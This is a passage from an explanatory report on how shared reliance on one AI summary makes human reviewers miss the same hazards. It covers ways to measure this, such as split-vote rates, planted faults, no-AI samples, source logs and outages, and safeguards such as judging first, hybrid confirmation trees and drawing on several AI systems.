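Known answers are hard to obtain, so a warning sign that needs fewer of them would be useful. Sasahara and colleagues suggest measuring how often a group splits. Independent people disagree fairly often because they make different mistakes, while people who share a source tend to agree. The *dissent deficit* is the shortfall in split votes compared with what independent judges would produce.

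Sasahara and colleagues count a vote as split if at least two people are on each side, since a single dissenter may just have made a slip. If *K* people each answer a yes-or-no question correctly with probability *p*, independently of one another, and q = 1 − p, the chance of a split is:

P(split) = 1 − qᴷ⁻¹(Kp + q) − pᴷ⁻¹(Kq + p)

The two subtracted terms are the chances that at most one person is right and that at most one is wrong. An organisation would estimate *p* from a sample of cases with known answers and calculate the expected share of splits. It would then compare this with the actual share in its ordinary work, where it would not need to know the right answers.

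Too few splits can also have innocent causes, as the following results for 14 advisers show. In every row, the advisers are right 70% of the time on average.

| Advisers | Questions | Share of votes that split |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | All equally hard | 95% |
| Independent | Half nearly a coin toss (51% right), half fairly easy (89% right) | 73% |
| Mildly correlated | All equally hard | 82.5% |
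| Strongly correlated | All equally hard | 63% |

The independent advisers in the second row split less often than the mildly correlated ones in the third only because they agree on the easy questions. Unequal skill can also reduce splits in a small group. If one member is much weaker than the rest, many disagreements will be between that person and everyone else, and these do not count as splits. The plant would have to account for both effects before attributing a low rate of splits to a shared source.

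A normal rate of splits does not prove independence either. Sasahara and colleagues give the example of four advisers who are all right on 50% of questions, divided two against two on 40%, and all wrong on 10%. Each is right 70% of the time. They split more often than independent advisers would (40% versus 26%), but they are also all wrong about 12 times as often.

The measure also works poorly for rare hazards. Most restart files contain nothing dangerous, so reviewers will usually agree for good reason, and a few missed valves would hardly change the overall rate. The measure requires at least four people, so it could not be used on the plant's three reviewers. Sasahara and colleagues developed it for AI advisers, although the mathematics applies equally to people. They have tried it only on simulated panels.

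### Planting known faults

An organisation can insert a false hazard and see who notices, rather than wait for a real one. Airports have done this for decades. Their software adds a stored image of a bomb, gun or knife to the X-ray images of about 1% to 4% of passengers' bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and learns at once whether the image was a test. In the European Union, screeners who miss too many test images must take extra training.

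The largest study of the method, *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, covers 1.2 million planted images and 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues first examined how many images it takes to tell good screeners from poor ones. They measured this by reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people and not luck. A reliability of 0.7, enough for a first indication, took about 100 images per screener if the images were hard enough. Averaged over the whole period, a reliability of 0.8 took 214 images and 0.9 took 481.

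The researchers then compared the scores with nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners who found more of the planted images were also more likely to find the real items. Overall, screeners detected 79% of the real items, a lower rate than for the planted images. Results on planted faults therefore help predict how well people find real ones, but they overstate how many real faults people would find.

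One reason may be that many planted images look unrealistic. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 of them and considered 34% unrealistic, for example because a gun lay on top of a small purse where no attacker would hide it. The share was 65% for items projected onto loose belongings in a tray and 8% for those inside a bag. Familiarity may also have helped screeners. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, detection rates rose over the four years, perhaps partly because the same images kept coming back.

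These results do not show whether screeners make the same mistakes. The software puts each item at a random position in whichever bag a screener is viewing, so two screeners rarely face the same test. The machines at this airport also had no automated explosives detection that could have misled everyone at once. To measure overlap, an organisation must give several people the same planted fault.

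Other researchers have planted errors in the automated aid itself. *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems* (Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues, 2025) tested professional screeners with a simulated explosives detector that drew a red frame around suspicious areas. For some screeners, the frame often marked something harmless while a gun or knife lay elsewhere in the same bag. Those screeners missed more knives.

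AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025) describes a similar test in medicine, in which 450 nursing students and a dozen nurses each judged 10 past intensive-care cases with and without help from an AI that predicted emergencies. When the AI's predictions were most accurate, the participants distinguished emergencies from other cases 53% to 67% better than without AI. When the predictions were most misleading, they did 96% to 120% worse. The researchers who ran the test say that it takes considerable planning and is slower and more expensive than testing an AI alone.

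Both experiments measured how well individuals performed, not how often several people failed on the same case. But they show that researchers can expose people to known AI errors and record how they respond. To count shared failures, researchers would only need to show each error to several people.

The plant could add a false fault, such as a failed valve test, to the inspection file. This would test both the AI and the reviewers, but the AI will usually include the fault in its summary, and the reviewers will find it there. A more efficient test is to delete a known hazard from the summary but leave it in the file, so that every trial shows what people do when the AI leaves something out.

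The plant could also test whether the harm comes from sharing a summary. It would give three reviewers either the same summary with one hazard missing or separate summaries that each lack a different hazard, as in Zinner's experiment with shared and separate false evidence. Under the assumptions of the earlier joint-miss model, all three reviewers would overlook a given missing hazard 44% of the time with the same summary and about 0.3% of the time with separate summaries.

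Planting has risks. Someone must make sure that a false fault does not lead to a real repair, or a deleted fault to a real restart. Reviewers may warn each other that a test is under way. Buser and colleagues also mention that a screener who learns that a bag contains no planted image may wrongly assume that it contains no threat.

### Judging a random sample without AI

An organisation can also have one group judge a random sample of its cases without AI and a second group judge the same cases with AI. Comparing their judgments shows which problems the AI users all miss but the other group finds. The judgments made without AI also provide the independent ratings of difficulty that the shuffling procedure needs.

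The organisation must choose at random which cases staff judge without the AI. If staff choose the cases themselves, they may pick the shortest files, and the two sets of cases will not be comparable. The organisation also has to keep the AI's conclusions from reaching these staff indirectly, such as through a colleague's memo with paragraphs pasted from the AI's summary.

The lung-scan experiments applied this comparison to people who work with AI. But half of the growths in those scans were malignant, and an ordinary workplace would have far fewer serious cases in its sample.

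People who are used to AI may also work differently when they lose it. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) found that people who had relied on an AI did worse on later tasks without it, and those who had asked it to solve tasks for them were more likely to give up. If the same thing happened at the plant, the sample without AI would contain more errors than the plant's reviews did before it bought the system, and the AI would look better by comparison. The lung-scan trainees, however, did better after using AI, so the direction of the bias is hard to predict. The current staff's performance without AI is the right baseline if the plant is deciding whether to switch its AI off now, but it may not be if the plant wants to know how the AI has changed its reviews.

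The sample can't reveal anything that people miss with or without AI. It also takes a lot of work. If a file takes three hours to read, having three people each read 50 files takes 450 hours in total.

### Logging sources

A log of what each person relied on can reveal a shared source before it causes an error. For each judgement, the plant would record the AI system and its version, a copy of the output, the documents the person opened, and the conclusion the person reached before any discussion. If all three approvals rest on one summary, the manager can see this the same day. Colin Powell's staff lacked such a record when they reviewed his speech on Iraq.

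*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes something similar for AI companies. For randomly selected pieces of AI-generated research work, a company would record whether a person had reviewed the work, how much AI had helped with the review, what defects the work contained, how serious they were and when someone discovered them. The record of AI help matters most here because a human review that relies on AI may repeat the original error. The paper also notes that much work is partly human and partly AI-generated, so companies may have to build systems that track which part is which.

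This is a proposal, and it would record defects in each piece of work without measuring whether reviewers missed the same defects. The closest to a real trial is the research on financial analysts' data subscriptions. The researchers could link shared sources to shared errors because the analysts' reports named their sources and companies later announced their earnings.

A log of the sources people used can show that they could have been misled together, but not that they were, unless the correct answers are known. Three reviewers may rely on the same summary, and it may be correct. They may also use three different systems that all omit the same detail, so that the log lists varied sources even though the reviewers share an error. The log will also miss unreported sources, such as a chatbot on a private phone. Software can collect most of the entries cheaply, but staff who feel watched have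 more reason to hide what they use.

### Comparing decisions during outages

An unplanned outage of an AI service lets an organisation compare decisions people make with and without the AI. If their decisions become less alike when the outage begins and converge again when the service returns, the AI was probably making them similar.

Xiaoxue He's study of retail investors during ChatGPT outages is the main attempt to do this with real users. The comparison is fair only if the causes of the outages did not also affect investors' decisions. She identified the causes of 11 of the 21 outages, including software bugs and power failures at data centres, and none had a plausible link to the stock market. She also repeated the analysis as if each outage had happened a day earlier and found no significant fall in trading.

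Some investors may have switched to another AI system during an outage, and if so, the true effect of AI is larger than she estimated. She also cites research by Even-Tov and colleagues on Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT, after which investors' holdings became more correlated. That could mean that each investor bought a narrower range of shares, not that investors became more alike, but either way, people change more than one habit when they lose a tool.

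An organisation could ask its own staff what they do when AI is unavailable. In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), office workers kept diaries while going without AI. They were asked what they had wanted the AI to do, how they solved the task without it and whether there was anything they could not finish. These questions cover people's experience rather than their errors, but the answers would show whether staff had worked from the original documents, turned to a colleague or put the task off until the AI came back.

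An organisation that already records its decisions can study AI outages at no extra cost. It can compare how similar people's decisions are with and without the AI. Any change in similarity may come from shared errors or from shared correct answers, so the organisation still needs to find out later who was right.

### How many cases does each method need?

Rare failures are hard to count. If the plant checks 100 known hazards and finds none that all three reviewers missed, the true rate of joint misses could still be as high as 3%. In the earlier example, the joint miss rate is 2.2% with the AI and 0.8% without it. At 2.2%, a test of 100 hazards has about an 11% chance of finding no joint misses.

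The table gives rough estimates of what each method would need if the plant reviewed 500 files a year and one in ten contained a serious hazard.

| Method | Cases needed | Tried on people who use AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting known hazards from summaries | About 50 deletions, each seen by all three reviewers | Similar tests with planted AI errors, but they measured individuals and not overlap |
| Random sample without AI | About 1,200 hazards judged both ways, or 12,000 ordinary files | Yes, in experiments with selected cases |
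| Source log | About 100 decisions to estimate how often reviewers share a source, but over 1,000 hazards to link this to joint misses | Proposed for AI companies; researchers have done a similar analysis of analysts' data services |
| Outages | 12,000 files reviewed during outages, or 1.2 million in total if the AI is down 1% of the time | Yes, on investors, without data on who used AI |

With 1,200 hazards, the plant would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 2.2% and 0.8%. Collecting that many from its ordinary work would take 24 years, by which time it would have replaced the AI many times. An organisation this small can't use outages either. They suit stock markets, where outages covered only about 1% of trading hours but Xiaoxue He had more than 1.5 million five-minute records of trading in individual shares.

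Deleting hazards needs far fewer cases because the plant can measure the AI's omissions and the reviewers' misses separately. It can run the AI on old files with 1,000 known hazards and count the omissions, which takes almost none of the reviewers' time. If the AI omits 5%, the estimate will be accurate to within about 1.4 percentage points. The reviewers then see only summaries with a hazard deleted. If all three miss the same 44% of deleted hazards, 50 deletions will be enough to estimate that share to within about 14 points. Multiplying 5% by 44% gives the joint miss rate of 2.2%.

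The calculation is accurate only if reviewers find deleted hazards as often as those the AI omits on its own. If the AI tends to omit things that are hard to find in the file, such as a failed test in a badly scanned table, reviewers will find a smaller share of its omissions than of the deliberate deletions. The plant can reduce this error by deleting hazards that the AI has left out of past summaries.

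## Do independent judgement and monitoring reduce the risk?

Independent judgement and monitoring can reduce the risk, provided that someone forms an opinion the AI has not influenced and that this opinion can change the outcome. An organisation can have people judge each case before they see the AI's output, have one reviewer work without the AI, or have a separate body monitor how the decisions turn out. The first two can stop an error before it does harm. Monitoring usually comes too late for the case itself, but it can find errors that every reviewer made.

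Most studies of these safeguards measure average accuracy, which does not show how often everyone misses the same hazard.

### The hybrid confirmation tree

*Beyond AI advice* compares two ways of combining people with an AI on yes-or-no questions. In the usual method, a person sees the AI's advice and then decides. In the *hybrid confirmation tree*, a person and an AI judge the case separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person, who also works without the AI's advice, breaks the tie.

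The researchers tested this on 10 existing datasets rather than with real teams. The datasets contained more than 41,000 judgements by 1,229 people, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfake videos and predicting who would be rearrested. For each case, the researchers formed every possible pair of people who had judged it without AI and worked out what the tree would have decided for each pair. They then compared the results with the decisions of people who had received AI advice.

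The tree was more accurate in all 10 datasets, by 4.45 percentage points on average. It also did better than AI advice with an explanation in 11 of 16 comparisons and worse in three. All three were in a task where people had to spot fake hotel reviews. People were right only 51% of the time on that task without AI, so a human tiebreaker was close to guessing and added little.

But the tree did worse than AI advice when the AI was wrong.

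| | AI right (77% of cases) | AI wrong (23% of cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the tree compared with AI advice | 10.4 points higher | 11.9 points lower |
| Advised people who disagreed with the AI and ended up right | 34% | 80% |
| Tiebreakers who chose the right answer | 71% | 47% |

People who disagree with an AI mostly keep their own answer. This protects them when the AI is wrong and costs them when it is right. The researchers separate two explanations with signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing yes-or-no judgements. If people accept contrary advice at a rate *H* when it is right and *F* when it is wrong, then:

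ability to tell good advice from bad = z(H) − z(F)

reluctance to take advice = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. With the average rates in the table, *H* is 34% and *F* is 20%, so ability is about 0.43 and reluctance about 0.63. An ability of zero would mean that people could not tell good advice from bad. The 80% therefore seems to reflect reluctance more than ability.

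A tiebreaker has no earlier answer to defend and must solve the case from scratch. Cases that mislead an AI are often hard for people too, which would explain why tiebreakers rejected only 47% of the AI's wrong answers that reached them. The AI was wrong in 23% of all cases, and the first person disagreed with it in about 13%. In the other 10% or so, the first person made the same mistake, so the tree accepted it without a tiebreaker.

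The tree's performance depends a lot on how accurate the tiebreaker is. In the five studies that allowed this comparison, the tree did 1 to 3 points worse than AI advice when the tiebreaker came from the least accurate third of people, and 6 to 17 points better when the tiebreaker came from the most accurate third. An organisation with few experts could therefore reserve them for settling disagreements. Real tiebreakers might also do better than the simulated ones, who did not know that anyone had disagreed and so had no reason to check more carefully.

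### When missed hazards matter most

The tree always gives the same answer as a majority vote among the AI and two people, but it skips the third vote when the first two agree. A majority vote makes sense if a false alarm and a missed hazard are equally bad, but two mistaken voters can overrule one correct warning.

At the plant, the AI omits 5% of hazards and a person reading the file misses 20%. If their errors are independent, a majority vote among the AI and two readers misses 5.6% of hazards, since at least two of the three must miss a hazard for the vote to miss it. Under the same assumption, only 1% of hazards would get through if a warning from either the AI or one reader were enough to hold up the restart, and the plant wouldn't need a second reader. But there would be more false alarms, and someone would have to investigate each one.

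In all 10 datasets, the tree still detected a larger share of the cancers, deepfakes and other targets than a person with AI advice did. At the plant, a single reviewer who relies on the summary misses 9.5% of hazards, compared with the tree's 5.6%. The 11.9-point loss combines false alarms and misses. The weakness is in how the tree settles disagreements, so the plant could keep the separate judgements but let the second person dismiss a warning about a valve only after someone has tested the valve.

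### Judging first, or working without AI

*Beyond AI advice* also provides some evidence on a simpler safeguard, asking people to judge first. In most of its datasets, the people who received AI advice had already judged the same cases without AI, some immediately beforehand and others at least two weeks earlier. They would have kept most of their correct answers and ignored most of the AI's corrections.

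The joint-miss model shows what that could mean for the plant. Suppose all three reviewers read the file, write down the hazards they find and then see the summary. Suppose also that they keep 80% of the hazards they found but the summary omits, and add 34% of those they missed but the summary includes. These rates come from quite different tasks, so the results are only illustrative.

| How the three reviewers work | Each one misses | All three miss |
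|---|---|---|
| All read the file, without AI | 20% | 0.8% |
| All have the AI summary | 9.5% | 2.2% |
| Two have the summary, one reads only the file | 9.5%, 9.5% and 20% | 0.65% |
| All read the file, then the summary | 14.3% | 0.45% |

Reviewers who judge before reading the AI summary are each less accurate than those who rely on it, but judging first cuts joint misses by four-fifths. Leaving one reviewer without AI reduces joint misses nearly as much and takes much less time, since only one person has to read all 300 pages every time. That person would have the worst individual error record of the three, so a manager who went by those records might tell them to start using the AI.

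Withholding the summary from one reviewer helps less when some hazards are hard for everyone to spot. In the earlier example with such hazards, where the AI omitted only hard ones, all three reviewers missed 3.2% of hazards when they shared the summary. Withholding it from one of them would lower this to 2.2%, a much smaller improvement.

### A second reader who sees the first opinion

In breast screening, some second readers see what the first reader marked. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the first reader is an AI. Four radiologists reviewed mammograms from 220 women, with boxes around the areas a first reader had found suspicious. The study randomized whether the first reader was an AI or one of five other radiologists, and whether the second reader knew which.

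The second readers were more critical of the AI than of human first readers. After accounting for whether the first reading was correct, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when the AI read first. Final accuracy was still lower with the AI first (80.8% against 85.0%), mainly because the AI raised many more false alarms and the second readers did not remove them all.

The extra scrutiny helped mostly with those false alarms. Before the second reading, the AI had found 83.6% of cancers and the human first readers had found 84.3%. The second readers raised these rates to 85.2% and 90.7%, a gain of less than 2 points for the AI and about 6 for the human first readers. The study included only 95 cancers, so the difference between these gains is uncertain.

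For AI and human first readers combined, the second readers missed 32 of the 52 cancers that the first reader had missed (62%), but only 13 of the 316 that the first reader had marked (4%). Some of those 52 cancers were probably hard for anyone to see. The lack of a box may also have discouraged second readers from looking closely, but they all saw the first reader's boxes, so the study's design does not separate the two causes. Telling second readers whether the first reader was an AI or a human takes little effort, and it raised the share of errors they corrected from 13.6% to 19.1%.

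Independence is only one influence on safety, as the large Swedish screening trial illustrates. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's final results for about 106,000 women. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the other, an AI determined whether one or two radiologists would read it and also marked suspicious areas for them. Screening detected 80.5% of cancers with the AI and 73.8% without it, and 98.5% of women without cancer got the all-clear in both groups.

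The AI group found more cancers despite having fewer independent human opinions, so a good enough AI can evidently make up for the loss of a second reader. But the trial had no group in which radiologists judged first and saw the AI's marks afterwards, so it cannot show whether more independent judgement would have helped radiologists find even more cancers.

### AI as the independent check

An AI can be the independent check if people do their work without it. Radpour argues that an AI's lapses differ from people's. People get tired, overlook things while concentrating on something else, and gradually come to accept small departures from the rules as normal. An AI has other faults, but it does not get tired. In Radpour's example, an exhausted researcher notices only 50% of hazards in a laboratory. If an AI caught 70%, and its errors were independent of the researcher's, the two together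 would miss 15%.

Radpour accepts that human judgement fails as a safeguard if people defer to the AI uncritically, because the errors then become correlated. A tired engineer and an AI could also both misread a badly scanned page.

*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* tests a design that meets Radpour's condition. Two radiologists judge first, and the AI can then send cases that neither of them suspected to a joint meeting. Among 15,356 women, this procedure found 115 cancers, 10 of which only the AI had flagged.

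The AI missed 13 cancers that the radiologists found. Four of these were triple-negative, an aggressive type, whereas the nine invasive cancers that only the AI found were all of a type with a better outlook. People and AI therefore made somewhat different mistakes, and neither could safely replace the other. The 115 cancers exclude any that all three readers missed, so the study cannot show how often the whole procedure failed.

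The extra warnings increased the number of cases that went to a meeting from 1,403 to 2,264, or 86 more for each additional cancer found. The number of women called back for further tests rose from 689 to 838.

### Why more checkers can mean less checking

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that more guards could make the sites less secure. Norman (2004) explains Sagan's three reasons and adds a fourth in *With safety and security, more can be less*.

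- Extra safeguards may be open to the same common-cause failure. A DC-10 aircraft had backup hydraulic lines, but they all ran through the same part of the fuselage, and damage there cut every one.
- People check less carefully when they know that others will check too. More than 100 people reviewed NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed apparently because someone had installed switches upside down.
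- People take more risks when they feel protected, as when drivers with seat belts go faster.
- Dedicated workers get round safeguards that slow them down, for example by propping open a locked door. This is Norman's addition.

Several things could undermine a check that is meant to be done without AI. If the check is on a decision to restart equipment after repairs, the reviewer might skim the file because two colleagues have already approved the restart, or the manager might allow less time for the repairs because a careful reviewer will look at them afterwards. A reviewer with a deadline might also paste the file into a chatbot without telling anyone, which would bring back the shared source of error that the check was meant to remove.

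How much this matters depends on how fast people's effort falls. In one of Sagan's examples, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn (2004) replied that a small change in this assumption reverses the conclusion. The table shows the chance that at least one guard succeeds.

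| Guards | Each loses 15 points per extra guard (Sagan) | Each keeps 85% of their effectiveness per extra guard | Each keeps 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Bunn points out that no public data showed how strong the effect is, and that many sites have large guard forces, which would be odd if the guards did nothing. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) later found support for two of Sagan's three reasons in a simulation.

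Experiments suggest that people make less effort mainly when they can see what a colleague has done. In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024), people searched images for rare targets, either alone or in pairs who worked one after the other. The second person searched for less time when the first person's marks were visible. When the marks were hidden, neither person made less effort than people working alone. Pairs still found more targets than individuals in both experiments.

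Some earlier studies that Cymek reviews are more worrying. When two people shared the job of checking an automated system's decisions in a simulated chemical plant, each checked less than a person working alone. In one study, the pair together checked no more decisions than one person did alone. In another, people who reviewed a document after a highly reliable colleague spent less time on it and missed more errors. If people react to a reliable AI in the same way, they will check the most reliable systems least carefully. Hiding earlier results from reviewers seems to help, but hiding the AI's reputation is harder.

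### Monitoring what happens afterwards

A monitoring body could be a hospital's safety office, a regulator or an outside auditor. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides the oversight of AI into three layers. Someone checks individual outputs as they appear, someone else looks for patterns across many cases and can have the system changed, and a compliance officer enforces laws and contracts. Monitoring works only if the people responsible have the relevant information, notice it and interpret it correctly. They also need the authority and the practical means to act.

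Shared errors are most likely to defeat the first of these requirements. If the plant's monitors see only AI summaries and signed restart forms, they can't learn about a valve that both leave out. If they search the files with the same AI, it could leave out the valve again. They need evidence from another source, such as maintenance records or equipment failures.

In breast screening, independent evidence comes from *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next scheduled screening. These cancers are often found because the woman notices symptoms, so their discovery does not depend on the AI or on the radiologists who used it. In the Swedish trial, Gommers and colleagues counted 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it. If the AI had been causing radiologists to overlook many dangerous cancers, the rate should have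 been higher with AI support.

A monitoring body that treated every interval cancer as a mistake would greatly overstate the number of errors. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists reviewed the original images for 46 interval cancers. They judged that screening had clearly missed 8 and that 19 had not been visible at all. An AI correctly marked 16 of the 46.

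Outcomes also accumulate slowly. Even with 106,000 women, the Swedish result was compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. With only 50 serious hazards a year, the plant would have to rely on tests with known hazards instead. Bunn recommends that outsiders design such tests for guards, because a guard force is unlikely to take seriously the idea that its own members are shirking, and the same advice seems sensible for reviewers.

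Adding overseers can recreate the problem of shared responsibility. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to an example from hiring, they found that two official overseers might each leave the work to the other. They tried the framework on four examples to see whether it was practical, but did not test whether it prevents harm. Clear duties and the power to suspend the AI are reasonable requirements for a monitoring body, though there is little evidence yet on how much they help.

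### Skills, costs and rules

An independent check depends on the reviewer's skill, which relying on AI may weaken. *Beyond AI advice* cites evidence that people who rely on satellite navigation learn their surroundings more slowly and less accurately, and early studies in which students who relied heavily on AI learned less. Other studies found benefits when people used AI only some of the time or tried a problem themselves first. The long-term effects are still unclear. If the plant's AI-free reviewer came to miss 40% of hazards instead of 20%, joint misses would double from 0.65% to 1.3%, which is worse than having no AI. Rotating the job monthly would keep more people in practice, but each person would get less practice.

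Separate judgement also takes time, but it can take less than the procedure it replaces. In the 10 datasets, the tree needed a tiebreaker in 20% to 49% of cases, so it used 1.2 to 1.5 people per case. Warren and colleagues found that replacing the second of two screening readers with an AI halved the number of ordinary human readings and increased arbitrations by 53%. If an arbitration takes five times as long as a reading, total reading time still falls by about 40%. The plant, however, bought the AI so that people would not have to read 300 pages, and having a reviewer work without it loses part of that saving.

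Some existing rules come close to requiring an AI-free check. Many screening programmes, including Germany's, require two independent radiologists to read each mammogram, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. If "independent" means only that the two do not confer, both could consult the same AI. The EU AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems, but people can oversee a system without judging any cases independently of it. The American practice of confirming a missile attack with two kinds of sensor is stricter, because the second confirmation must come from separate evidence. An equivalent rule for the plant would name a reviewer who works without AI, require that person to open the original file, and withhold the summary and colleagues' conclusions until the reviewer has written down their own.

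## Does drawing on several AI systems or other sources reduce the risk?

Using several sources reduces the risk if they do not share the cause of the error. Comparing three AI systems can reveal an error that only one of them makes, but all three will repeat a mistake that is already in the file they read. The experiments below mostly show that variety helps, but much less than it would if the sources' errors were independent.

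### Systems, evidence and people

Suppose the plant's inspector recorded the failed test under the wrong valve number. Even if the three reviewers used chatbots from three companies and each chatbot summarised page 212 accurately, all three reviewers would send someone to replace a working valve. A new pressure test would expose the mistake because its result does not depend on what the inspector wrote.

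| What varies | Shared cause it can remove | Shared cause that remains |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems | An omission peculiar to one system, or a hacked or faulty provider | Faults common to all the systems, and errors in the file |
| Evidence | A missing page, a false report or a bad measurement | A habit of misreading every source in the same way |
| People | One person's blind spots | Whatever their common source leaves out |

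People often bring their own evidence. An operator may remember which valve leaked last winter, and that memory helps the group more than another careful reading of the summary.

### Separately written programs

Engineers tested whether variety reduces errors long before chatbots existed. In N-version programming, several people write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. This can make the result much more reliable if the versions fail independently.

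In the classic test, published in 1986 as *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. The students worked from the same specification and agreed not to discuss it. Each program had to pass 200 random test cases. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million more and compared the results with those of a reference program.

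Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of the cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases. The researchers' test statistic implies that there would have been about 126 such cases if the programs had failed independently. Eight programs failed together on two of the 1,255 cases.

Using students from two universities did not prevent shared faults. In a first analysis, every fault that several programs shared appeared at both universities. One task was to decide whether three points lie on a straight line, which they do if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. The students had not copied each other, but they gave similar answers when asked which parts of the problem were hardest, so finding the same parts difficult probably explains much of the overlap.

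Knight and Leveson concluded that the method may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it is useless. Their programs were short, and the result might not hold for other problems.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. They combined 23 models with three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the first 200 tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million further cases, compared with about 115 expected by chance. They traced many of these failures to hard or ambiguous passages in the specification, which all the systems used.

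Voting still helped a great deal. On average, a single program failed on 387 of the million cases, and a majority vote of three programs failed on 131. About two-thirds of all possible trios never failed. If the errors had been independent, however, the average trio would have failed on fewer than one case.

Asking different models helps more than asking one model several times. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had 12 models solve 224 programming problems. Majority voting achieved 43% of the improvement that independent errors would have allowed for groups of three programs and 44% for groups of five, but under 30% when one model had written the whole group. Changing the programming language or the wording of the request made much less difference than changing the model.

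These results suggest that people who consult several AI systems should use different ones, but should not multiply the systems' error rates to estimate the chance that all of them are wrong. Both studies of AI-written code compare the overlap in errors with a baseline that assumes every test is equally hard, so part of the excess overlap arises because some tests are harder than others, whichever systems are used.

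### One, three or five AI advisers

A person who consults several AI systems has to decide how to use their answers, whereas a vote between programs is automatic. Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment also tested whether three or five advisers are more useful than one. Each participant judged 50 cases, predicting incomes, reoffending or whether a speed-dater would want a second meeting. Participants were right 64% of the time before they saw any advice.

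Three advisers were better than one on two of the three tasks. Average accuracy rose from 70.6% with one adviser to 73.7% with three on the income task, and median accuracy rose from 64% to 68% on the dating task. The number of advisers made no clear difference on the reoffending task. Five advisers were not significantly better than one on any task.

The participants did not simply count how many advisers gave each answer. The advisers were each 70% accurate. If their errors had been independent, the majority would have been right 78% of the time with three advisers and 84% with five, according to Condorcet's theorem. The advisers had all learned from the same data, so their majorities were probably less accurate than that. Even so, Tsuchiya and Baba cite earlier research in which people preferred to choose among opinions but rarely did better than a plain average.

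Unanimous advice strongly influenced participants, whether the advisers were right or wrong. The table covers cases with three advisers in which the participant initially disagreed with the majority.

| Task | Kept a correct answer when all three were wrong | Kept it when two were wrong | Switched to a correct answer when all three gave it | Switched when two gave it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 21% | 60% | 90% | 46% |
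| Reoffending | 42% | 75% | 54% | 31% |
| Dating | 32% | 65% | 59% | 37% |

A single dissenting adviser thus kept many people from abandoning correct answers, but also kept many from correcting wrong ones. The same happened with five advisers. In the reoffending task, participants who disagreed with the majority switched to its answer 67% of the time if all five advisers agreed, 38% if one dissented and 21% if two did. When the advisers split three to two, their advice did not significantly improve accuracy in any task, and people became less confident in the income and reoffending tasks.

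The researchers recorded when the three advisers happened to agree, rather than assigning agreement at random. A case that misleads all three may also leave a person unsure of a correct answer, so part of the difference between the columns could come from the cases rather than from the advisers' agreement.

The advisers were also unusually varied. They were simple statistical models, chosen so that each was right on exactly 35 of the 50 cases but not always on the same ones. Chatbots from different companies often make the same mistakes, so someone who consults three of them may get conflicting answers less often, and the same wrong answer from all three more often, than these participants did.

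### How to read a split

Disagreement is normal even among excellent advisers. If 20 independent advisers are each right 90% of the time, an average of two will be wrong. Sasahara and colleagues calculate that at least two of the 20 will be on each side in about 61% of cases, although the majority will be right more than 99.999% of the time.

If each adviser is right less than 80% of the time, a split eventually becomes more common than a correct majority as the panel grows. At 70% accuracy, this happens with 14 advisers. A panel can be both divided and right, so more frequent splits do not mean that the majority has become less accurate.

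How much a split should worry the user depends on its margin. If the advisers are independent and equally accurate, and both answers were equally likely beforehand, the odds that the majority is right are:

odds = (p / (1 − p))^(majority − minority)

If each adviser's chance of being right, *p*, is 0.7, an 8–6 split gives odds of (0.7/0.3)², or about 5.4 to 1, that the majority is right, which is a probability of 84.5%. The odds depend only on the difference between the two counts, so an 8–6 split is exactly as convincing as a 2–0 vote. Before seeing the votes, the user could have expected the majority of 14 advisers to be right 93.8% of the time, so it is correct to trust the majority somewhat less after a narrow vote.

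The formula fails if some of the advisers share a source. Suppose eight people at the plant give an opinion on a valve, and five say it is sound while three say it is faulty. Each opinion is right 70% of the time. If all eight are independent, the chance that the valve is sound is 84.5%. If instead the five are repeating one AI summary and the three have each examined separate evidence, the five count as only one opinion against three, and the chance that the valve is faulty is 84.5%. A manager who sees only the count cannot tell these situations apart, which is another reason to record what each person relied on.

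Acting on the more likely answer can also be a mistake. A valve that is 84.5% likely to be sound still has a 15.5% chance of being faulty, and most plants would test it before a restart.

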